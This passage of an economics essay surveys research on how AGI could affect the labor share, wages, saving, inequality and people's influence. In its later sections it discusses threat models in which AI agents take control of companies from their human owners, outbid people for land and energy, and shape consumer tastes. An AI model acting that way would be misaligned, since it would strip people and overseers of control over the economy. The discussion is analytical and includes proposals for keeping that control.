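The income effect doesn't show up when consumption is divided into broad sectors. When Hubmer divided it into only manufactured goods and services, the covariance was close to zero because the two had similar labor content. With 22 groups, he recovered more than 90 percent of the covariance. That helps explain why *Capital Labor Substitution, Structural Change, and the Labor Income Share*, which divides the economy into manufacturing and services, concludes that nonhomothetic preferences hardly mattered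 for the shift between them.

The covariance implied by the 22 groups is about 0.054. Multiplied by the growth in consumption per person between 1982 and 2007, this gives a rise of 3.4 points, close to the 3.5 in the table. Housing alone accounts for more than half of this covariance. Much of the measured income effect therefore comes from richer households spending a smaller share on rent, most of which goes to owners of land and buildings. Less of it comes from their spending more on teachers, waiters and nurses. Hubmer reports that richer households still favor labor-intensive goods when he leaves out any one sector, but without housing the effect on the labor share would be much smaller.

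Comin and colleagues, however, found the reverse, that housing is among the most income-sensitive parts of the budget. If they are right, growth has helped wages much less than Hubmer's figures suggest. The disagreement would matter even more after AGI, because machines can't make more land.

Hubmer's elasticity of 1.35 is also contested. Jones and Tonetti report a range well below 1, and at such values cheaper machines would raise the labor share. The estimates differ partly because Hubmer's includes outsourcing and changes of supplier along the whole chain and, over 25 years, machines taking over new tasks. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, found that the labor share of the median firm in manufacturing and retail rose even as the total for those sectors fell, because large firms automated more tasks. A low elasticity might therefore describe the typical firm well but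 not the economy as a whole.

Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, give a different reason why automation hasn't replaced labor. In their model, people buy more sophisticated goods as they get richer, and automating those goods takes better machines, which stay scarce. Rising incomes therefore help workers only while the next good is hard to automate, and AGI is assumed to make it easy.

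Hubmer's rule can still describe an economy with AGI if the labor content of goods changes. Suppose human-intrinsic goods, whose value depends on a person having provided them, have a labor content of 100 percent and everything else has none. The labor share then equals the share of spending that goes to human-intrinsic goods. If these goods account for 10 percent of spending and have an income elasticity of 1.5, doubling everyone's real spending at constant relative prices raises the labor share by 4 percentage points. If they account for 1 percent, the same doubling raises it by less than half a point.

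### Wages that stop keeping up

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) shows how the labor share can vanish while wages stay up. In its model, AGI can do any task, but each task takes computing power, which is always finite. A worker who does a task frees the computing power AGI would have used on it, and the value of that computing power sets the wage.

Suppose all the workers in an economy can do the work of 100 units of computing power, and each unit produces $1 of output. With 100 units of actual computing power, output is $200 and workers earn half of it. With 9,900 units, output is $10,000 and workers still earn $100, which is now 1 percent of the total. The share would be far smaller with Restrepo's numbers. At the top of the range he cites, a human brain performs about 10^18 calculations a second, so billions of people perform roughly 10^27 or 10^28, while the world's computers might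 in the long run reach 10^54.

Restrepo also argues that total pay can't fall below its level before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that outside, moving them there would raise the economy's output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid data centers for them, and pay could fall. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, because AGI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if pay did fall, he says, the combined income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. People who live only on their pay could still be worse off.

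The result is about workers as a group. People whose skill is the only way to do a task earn a premium for its scarcity, which they lose once AI can do the task. If computing power limits automation, they lose the premium gradually, because firms automate a task only when they have computing power to spare. If algorithms are the limit, firms automate a task as soon as an algorithm can do it, and wages for the last task a worker could do drop at once.

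Restrepo's model assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch. He asks whether a parent would really keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it wasn't a person. But if human-intrinsic demand leads buyers to reject a machine however good it is, the cap on wages disappears for that work.

Without a cap, wages would rise with the economy only if the work were also what Restrepo calls a bottleneck, meaning that its price climbs without limit when everything else grows and the supply of that work doesn't. Human work is a bottleneck in Trammell's formula with a fixed ceiling on the well-being that machines can provide, but not in his formula where machine-made experiences compete for people's time. Restrepo suspects that hospitality, live performance, arts and crafts are "supplementary", meaning that people value them without paying ever more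 for them. He offers these only as examples, but Imas's forecast relies on them. If Restrepo is right, performers and hosts might keep their jobs permanently and still earn a shrinking share of total income.

### The path to 2030

Restrepo describes where the economy would end up and gives no dates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper, follows the American economy year by year to 2030 under three assumptions about AI. It gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

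| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in office, professional, managerial and sales jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
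| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the one-third increase in GDP. The shift is smaller in the substantial case, but the labor share still falls by almost as much in four years as the American labor share fell in the four decades after 1980. The same working paper includes a survey of 10,980 American adults. When the model is run with their median answers about what AI will do and how widely people will use it, the results are close to the substantial case.

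In the model by Korinek and colleagues, wages hold up outside the affected occupations, for electricians, for instance, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is set at 0.5. At that value, the affected tasks are a poor substitute for the other work, so the other work limits total output and its price rises, which is Baumol's price effect. The model has no income effect because it has a single final good and no consumers who change what they buy as they get richer. It therefore can't be used to test whether demand for human work would hold up the labor share.

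The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The 34 percent raise for electricians, builders and carers depends on machines being unable to do their work. The extreme case therefore falls short of AGI as defined here, and it gives no reason to think that the labor share would settle at 45 percent.

How fast investors can build new machines also affects the split. If capital were available without limit at a constant return, the average wage in the substantial case would rise by about 5.5 percent instead of about 2. Workers do better when machines are plentiful and cheap to rent, as long as there is work that machines can't do.

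### Whose wants count

An income effect depends on the money people actually have. If AGI makes a country ten times richer but leaves nine tenths of its people no better off, average income rises, but those people have no extra money to spend on a private tutor or a human nurse, so their wish for one creates no jobs.

Suppose AGI adds $1 million a year to a town's income. If one owner receives it all, spends 40 percent and puts 30 percent of that spending into services done by people, the town's service workers receive $120,000. If 100 households receive $10,000 each, spend 90 percent and put 15 percent of that spending into the same services, the workers receive $135,000. The owner puts twice as large a share of her spending into these services, but the workers receive less because she saves 60 percent of the money.

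Savings still pay for something, usually machines, buildings or software. In Hubmer's supplement, consumer spending shifted toward labor-intensive goods between 1982 and 2012, which added 3 points to its labor content. Investment spending did not shift. Over the period, labor content fell by 13.1 points for investment and 5.5 points for consumption. The income effect therefore does less to raise the labor content of spending in an economy that saves and invests more of its income.

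Inequality can also benefit labor. In American data, the labor content of a household's basket rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its spending. Under that pattern, moving money from poor to rich households raises total spending on labor-intensive goods. Hubmer calculates that the growth of inequality between 1982 and 2007 strengthened the income effect by at most 5 to 14 percent. But the pattern doesn't hold among the top few percent of households, who would probably own most of the capital after AGI.

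Governments and insurers also influence what gets bought. Health care was about 3 percent of what households in the American survey paid for themselves, but 17 percent of total consumption. The part of nurses' pay that comes from this difference depends on rules about what public programs and insurers cover. After AGI, rules on whether hospitals must offer a human nurse or must use a cheaper machine could add or remove more jobs than any change in household tastes.

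Restrepo mentions two ways to spread the income from computing power. A government could tax it and pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. Anthropic (2026), an AI developer with an interest in the subject, says in its *Economic Policy Framework* that the main difficulty will be sharing the gains, because growth will need little encouragement. Either transfer would change what the economy produces as well as who can afford it. Judging by how households spend today, more of the money would go to food at home and rent, and less to private education, if it reached everyone than if it went to the rich.

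### Could spending collapse?

Imas has also suggested that automation could cause demand to collapse. People who live on wages spend nearly all of them, while owners of capital spend a much smaller part of each extra dollar. If AI quickly moves income from workers to owners, sales could fall short of what firms can produce. Firms would then lay off more people, and sales would fall again.

In an economy of $100, suppose workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners spend 50 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, consumers spend $77 and investment has to make up the other $23. With a labor share of 45 percent, consumers spend about $70, so investment has to make up about $30. If it doesn't, the economy shrinks until saving and investment match again.

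The standard objection is that owners lend or invest their savings, so the money isn't lost. If too few borrowers want it, interest rates fall until more do. Central banks can push rates down faster, and governments can send people money. Prices can also fall when machines make goods for almost nothing, so a smaller sum buys more of them.

A rapid AI boom would also need a lot of saving. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues start with capital worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP. Investors would compete for funds, and the return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. A glut of unspent income therefore seems unlikely, at least while the investment boom lasts.

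None of this rules out a slump. Korinek and colleagues point out that their model leaves out how lost incomes reduce sales, so its 11.9 percent unemployment comes only from the time people take to change occupations. Cutting interest rates works slowly and stops working once they are near zero, and a government might not send the money. The danger seems greatest if mass layoffs come before the investment or after it ends. The case for a slump is weaker over decades, because an economy can run for a long time on the spending and investment of a few people, however bad that is for everyone else.

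### Countries that sell to rich countries

Imas's forecast leaves out countries that make commodities for rich ones. Workers who lose factory or office jobs in a rich country live among people whose incomes are rising and who might pay for care, teaching or hospitality. A garment worker in an exporting country has customers abroad. If a robot factory near those customers undercuts her employer, her country loses the export income, and the new spending on human services happens abroad too. She can earn some of that money only by emigrating or serving tourists.

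The income effect works differently at low incomes, where manufactured goods can still be a luxury. When people in poor countries get richer, they first buy more of these goods, which are among the easiest things for machines to make. Human services take a larger share of spending only after incomes have risen a good deal.

Cheap machine-made goods would help poorer households more than rich ones, because goods take up more of their budgets, but only if they have money to buy them. A country without its own computing power, and with little left to export, could be unable to afford many imports even at very low prices, and transfers within rich countries wouldn't reach it.

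### Prices that fall for some and rise for others

Two households with the same money income can fare differently if they buy different things. Suppose automated goods become 100 times cheaper, everything else (such as rent and human services) doubles in price, and money incomes don't change. A household that used to spend 80 percent of its budget on automated goods can now buy its old basket for 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 2, or 41 percent of its budget. One that spent 40 percent on them needs 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 2, or 120 percent. A household breaks even if it used to spend about half its budget on automated goods.

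The cost of the old basket overstates households' losses, since people buy more of what has become cheap. The next table shows how much of its old budget each household needs to be as well off as before, assuming an income elasticity of 1 for both kinds of goods.

| Share of budget once spent on automated goods | Old basket | Same well-being, σ = 0.26 | Same well-being, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
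| 80% | 41% | 25% | 13% |
| 40% | 120% | 102% | 79% |

The second household is clearly better off if σ is 0.5, even though it can't afford what it used to buy, but slightly worse off if σ is 0.26. Both values come from Comin and colleagues' estimates, so we can't tell from past data whether this household would gain or lose.

It isn't obvious which households would be in which row. Poor households spend a larger share of their budgets on food, clothing and utilities, so lower prices for these would help them. They also spend a larger share on housing. Among American households, the richest quarter's housing share was about a fifth smaller than the poorest quarter's, so a doubling of rents would hurt poor tenants most. The rich spend a larger share on education and entertainment, and they would pay more for those if people kept providing them.

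When the price of a human service doubles, so does the income of whoever is paid for it. Suppose human services double in price and automated goods become almost free. A nurse who spent 40 percent of her budget on automated goods and the rest on human services can afford her old basket 1.7 times over if her pay also doubles. A pensioner with the same tastes and a fixed income can afford only 83 percent of it. A landlord whose rent doubles gains in the same way as the nurse, without working for it.

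### Measuring well-being when tastes change with income

Official price indexes use an average basket of purchases. If the products the rich buy get cheaper faster than those the poor buy, the index understates inflation for the poor, as Jaravel found in American retail. After AGI, a single inflation figure could be far too low for tenants and far too high for homeowners.

Separate indexes for rich and poor don't fully solve the problem, because a household's tastes change with its income. Economists therefore measure well-being as the amount of money a household would need, at some fixed set of prices, to be as well off as it is. That amount depends on which prices they fix, as the size of the income effect did in the earlier example of food at half price.

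Jaravel and Lashkari apply this approach to the United States from 1955 to 2019 in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*. They convert each year's spending into 2019 prices using the inflation faced by people at that year's standard of living. The usual method lets the basket drift toward what richer people buy. Because prices of those products rose more slowly, the method makes Americans in 1955 look about 11.5 percent poorer than they were and overstates growth since then by 0.18 percentage points a year.

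Baqaee and Burstein show in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* that the effect of structural change on well-being depends on its cause. Standard growth figures weight each year's price changes by that year's spending shares. Those weights are correct if services gained share only because they became more expensive. But if services gained share because people got richer, someone with today's standard of living would have spent a larger share on services in earlier years too, so slow productivity growth in services reduced her gains by more than the low early weights imply. Baqaee and Burstein find that in this case structural change reduces the growth of well-being by roughly twice as much as standard measures of Baumol's cost disease suggest.

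The split between income and price effects therefore affects how much better off people are, as well as what they buy. If people want more human care and company as they get richer, a price index based on what they buy today gives those things too little weight. It would count the collapse in the price of manufactured goods as an enormous gain, even for people who by then mostly wanted other people's time.

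## How spending and saving affect who has influence

A person can be much better off, whichever price index is used, and still lose influence over what the economy makes and how the government treats her. Most adults now have some influence as workers, because employers need them and must offer terms they will accept. They also have some influence as buyers, because firms make what sells. People who own shares, land or businesses have another source of income and sometimes a vote on what a company does.

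After AGI, all three would depend partly on whether spending goes to human work or to machine-made goods.

| Source of influence | If spending flows to human work | If spending flows to machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Workers can still bargain, but mostly over services such as care and entertainment | Employers lose little or nothing when people stop work |
| Buying | Wages give many people money to spend | Owners and people who live on transfers do nearly all the buying |
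| Owning | Some workers can save and become owners | Owners keep almost all income and can reinvest it without hiring anyone |

Even in the first case, workers would have less power than one might expect from their pay. Musicians and carers could go on strike, but the power stations, farms and arms factories would keep running. Their pay might matter more as a source of taxes. Governments would still depend on people's earnings if most income were wages, but not if it came from machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares the latter situation to countries that live on oil money, whose rulers can be less attentive to their citizens.

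### A labor share that spreads little influence

Trammell's Forethought essay describes two ways the labor share could stay above zero without making much difference. It could settle below 5 percent, or a few top entertainers could earn most of it.

Suppose AGI raises a country's income from $100 to $1,000. With a labor share of 5 percent, pay totals $50 and owners receive 19 times as much. Workers might live well on that if machine-made goods were cheap enough, but owners could outbid them for anything in limited supply, such as city land or advertising time before an election. Now suppose the labor share is 30 percent, so pay totals $300, but star workers earn $280 of it. All other workers share $20. If the labor share was 60 percent before AGI, workers earned $60 then, three times as much.

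Among human services, spending on care spreads pay more widely than spending on star performers, because a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, while a broadcast lets one singer reach millions of people. The number of buyers matters too, because if a few owners did most of the buying, many workers would depend on pleasing them.

### Why inequality might stop correcting itself

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past. When owners added machines faster than the workforce grew, there were too few people to use them all, so each extra machine earned less and wages rose. This limited how much saving by the rich could increase inequality. Robots that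 can run and build other robots don't need extra workers, so owners could keep accumulating them without driving down the return, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owned them.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of them and the poorest half own 1 percent. Poorer households that own anything often own part of a house, which can't be used to make chips or robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

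They expect inequality to keep rising, because the rich will probably continue to save more and earn more on their savings. Large investors can buy into private companies while those companies are growing fastest, and private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell later told Patel his best guess is that investing in the whole economy will become easier again for ordinary people.

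Inheritance would matter far more than it does now. A young person without family money can currently earn a wage, save some of it and retire on the proceeds. Poor countries can catch up by importing machines that make their workers more productive. Both routes depend on labor being valuable. If it isn't, a child's wealth depends on how much her parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. An heir who spends half the family fortune permanently halves the family's wealth relative to other families. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to set up trusts that keep heirs from spending the capital, and they expect charitable foundations that spend slowly to grow in the same way.

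Attitudes to risk also matter. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 100 percent or lose 60 percent each year, which is an average gain of 20 percent. Someone who puts everything into it loses 20 percent over one good year and one bad one. Someone who puts in a third each year and keeps the rest in cash gains nearly 7 percent over the same two years. The second investor is following the Kelly rule, which balances growth against the danger of ruin. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who stay close to this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run.

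### Replies to the argument

Trammell and Imas disagree about whether buyers will move rapidly to human-made versions of products as machine-made goods become plentiful. Trammell and Patel assume they won't. They define full automation to mean that every product has a machine-made alternative close enough to prevent this. If buyers do move, returns on capital fall and wages take a larger share of income, as in the past.

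In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. For that to happen, capital would have to grow forever relative to labor, unless workers become worthless at every task. Owners will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover wear and obsolescence and to compensate them for waiting to spend. If better models cut the value of existing equipment by 30 percent a year and savers want another 3 percent, every new machine has to earn 33 percent a year. If the return falls below that, owners stop adding capital, perhaps when it receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

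This is a good objection to the extreme forecast, but it does less to ease the worry about influence, because owners who received 80 percent of income would have four times as much to spend as workers. The 33 percent is also easier to earn than it looks. Machines become obsolete because better ones go on sale, so each dollar invested buys more capacity than it did the year before.

Other critics doubt that today's rich and their heirs would keep their wealth. Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. The fastest growth was in factories and railways, and most of the gains went to newcomers. Beren expects AI agents to be the newcomers next time, because they would understand the new industries better than human investors and would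 run the companies those investors nominally owned. Even if the original owners lost only 1 percent of their share in each round of growth, they would keep about 37 percent of it after 100 rounds. If they lost half each time, they would keep less than 1 percent after seven.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, adds that the argument depends on legal systems continuing to enforce people's property claims against AIs far more capable than those people. He also asks why it would matter that someone else owned a galaxy if everyone had plenty, and the only good answer he accepts is that great wealth turns into power.

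Whether people stay the main owners depends on whether AIs can hold property, or control companies that their human owners can't supervise, and data on what people buy can't settle either question.

### Savers outgrow spenders

Income elasticities don't account for changes in whose spending most affects demand. If some owners save more than others for long enough, they end up with most of the wealth, and the economy produces what they want.

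Suppose all wealth earns 20 percent a year. One group owns 1 percent of it and saves 90 percent of its income, while everyone else saves half. Both groups spend half of their consumption budget on human work and use all their savings to buy machines. The table leaves out what workers do with their wages.

| Years from now | Big savers' share of wealth | Share of owners' income spent on human work |
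|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% |
| 50 | 25% | 20% |
| 100 | 92% | 7% |

The share going to human work falls by almost three quarters, although everyone gets richer and nobody's tastes change. Even if human work were such a strong luxury that both groups came to consume nothing else, it would receive only 13 percent of owners' income after a century. The shift is slower when the return is lower, and at 5 percent instead of 20, the big savers would own only 7 percent of wealth after 100 years.

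People may save like this for many reasons. Some want to fund a cause without limit, or to outspend rivals in politics or religion, which makes their money a contest good. Others compete for status. The very rich already buy sports teams and newspapers, which bring prestige as well as income. Trammell suggests in the Forethought essay that the purest form of this contest is to own the most. He thinks that once machines can build machines without workers, two people racing to own more capital could in principle push capital's share of income toward 100 percent. Patel gave Mark Zuckerberg as an example of someone who pays for human services, such as martial arts instructors, but leaves most of his wealth invested in Meta.

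Imas objects that people usually accumulate wealth to be admired, and that great industrialists eventually built libraries. He also expects returns to fall once people have enough machine-made goods, which would encourage the rich to spend more. Trammell replies that some people already want to accumulate without limit, but they haven't taken over the economy, because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Longer lives and stricter trusts could remove those checks. Imas concedes that wealth could become so concentrated that a few exceptional people would be enough to take over the economy.

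Firms run by AI could face the same selection. Those that reinvest most would grow fastest, and a preference for human company wouldn't help them grow. Imas suggests that human evolution might favor this preference, because people who want to be with other people are more likely to find partners and have children. But having children increases the number of people with the preference without giving them more money. If most income came from capital, a large family would divide its inheritance among more heirs.

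### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers also finance investment, through pensions and bank deposits. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model "breakaway", the point at which people who own machines and AI no longer need workers' money because their own savings are enough to maintain the automated economy and keep extending it.

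In an invented example, an economy produces $100 a year and needs $25 of investment. Owners receive half the income and save 40 percent of it, and workers receive the other half and save 10 percent, so owners supply $20 of the investment and workers $5. If further automation gives owners 65 percent of income, they can supply all $25 themselves even if total output falls to $98. One of Edhan and Hellman's main results is that automation can become self-financing by shifting income to owners, without making the economy more productive.

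In the model, wages can hold up at that point if AI makes people much more productive at the tasks they still do. But workers would lose influence as savers, perhaps even before breakaway, because investors who expect it have reason to rely less on workers' money while that money is still useful.

Edhan and Hellman also describe earlier models that differ on how easily this happens. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) showed that replacing workers can reduce later investment, because displaced workers have less to save. In Caballero's 2026 model, richer people save more and asset prices respond, and these effects can sustain an economy with a lot of capital.

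### Could firms do without human buyers?

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, by the LessWrong writer cousin_it (2026), calls it a fallacy that owners would have to support everyone else's income because companies need customers, an idea some people find reassuring. Lions would eat a farmer's food, but the farmer gains nothing from feeding them. Firms likewise want customers who can give them something in return, and another AI company can do that. It can buy energy, sell its work to other firms and use the proceeds to acquire more land and machines.

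Spending could therefore stay high while most people did very little of it. The national accounts would show a growing economy, because machines that firms buy count as investment. cousin_it also expects competition to make firms with human owners behave just like firms without any. That is less certain, because companies that pay large dividends can survive for a long time if they have little competition, and governments can limit what firms can take over.

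Kulveit and colleagues give a fuller account of what people would lose. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP and most income comes from work, so the economy mostly consists of people working to make things that people want. Coffee, for example, reaches the shops without anyone planning it, because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money and customers have money to spend. Boycotts, strikes and elections give people some deliberate control, but Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's everyday dependence on people matters more.

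They distinguish two ways people could lose influence. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever while AI systems direct a growing share of resources to ends that have little to do with them. Income elasticities would still describe what households bought, but households would be a small part of the market. In "absolute disempowerment", AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even necessities such as food and housing become hard to afford, though cheap machine-made entertainment might be plentiful.

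Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI systems that recommend products, write stories and act as companions could change people's tastes. People could then spend less on human work for reasons unrelated to prices or incomes.

The 70 percent figure overstates how widely people now share this control, because rich households spend much more than poor ones. The argument is also stronger for workers than for owners. Machines that can do all the work would clearly weaken people's bargaining power, but AIs would direct most spending only if they controlled wealth against its owners' wishes or if owners stopped trying to supervise them.

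### Keeping people's influence without their work

People who don't work can still be influential. Trammell and Ho note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to groups whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. If owners remain human and AI systems follow their instructions, the owners can also ask the systems for honest advice about where the economy is heading and change course. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in a democracy, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

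Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would make people depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could cause damage. In a comment under their essay, Kulveit replied that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have reason to treat a free population as a danger.

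Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control over capital they would give people.

| Proposal | What people receive | How they could influence firms |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Electing a government that taxes and regulates firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | Electing the government that votes those shares |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Voting as shareholders, even if the firm moves abroad |
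| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Ownership of machines they can shut down | Stopping production, much as strikers do |

They admit that the last idea may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. They include it because it would replace the leverage workers have when they strike.

Imas told Patel that a basic income would leave people at the mercy of whoever was in power, and he sees shares as safer because people would hold them as property. Choosing the shares is difficult, since a fund that held today's leading AI companies might miss the firms that eventually made the money. People could buy shares with a cash income, but many might spend it all and fall further behind the owners who saved. Trammell and Ho therefore mention limits on selling the shares.

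These schemes also need funding. Trammell and Patel favor a steep worldwide tax on large fortunes, especially large inheritances, because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves. If returns were higher, a tax in one country would drive capital away faster than it does today. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or about seven months at a 100 percent return.

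Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would lead savers to build fewer machines, which would lower wages while people still worked alongside them. A flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, but Trammell and Patel point out that it would let ownership keep concentrating. Owners can't move land and minerals abroad to avoid a tax, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income.

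Another proposal would make the rich spend a minimum amount, as American foundations already must. In the example of the two groups of owners, if everyone had to consume at least half of their income, the big savers would never pull ahead and human work would keep its 25 percent share. Mowshowitz thinks such a rule would be hard to define and cause enormous waste. Owners could also still spend the money on machine-made goods.

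Beren would act earlier, by preventing anyone from creating AI agents that can support and copy themselves without human oversight. That would protect people's place as owners without spreading ownership among them. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the share of GDP that goes to AI and the number of major company decisions that AI systems make, so people can see a loss of control while it is happening. Timing also affects the choice between cash and shares. Imas told Patel that a fund of shares couldn't help people who lost their jobs within six months. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would protect them from the day it became law. He expects countries to need both.
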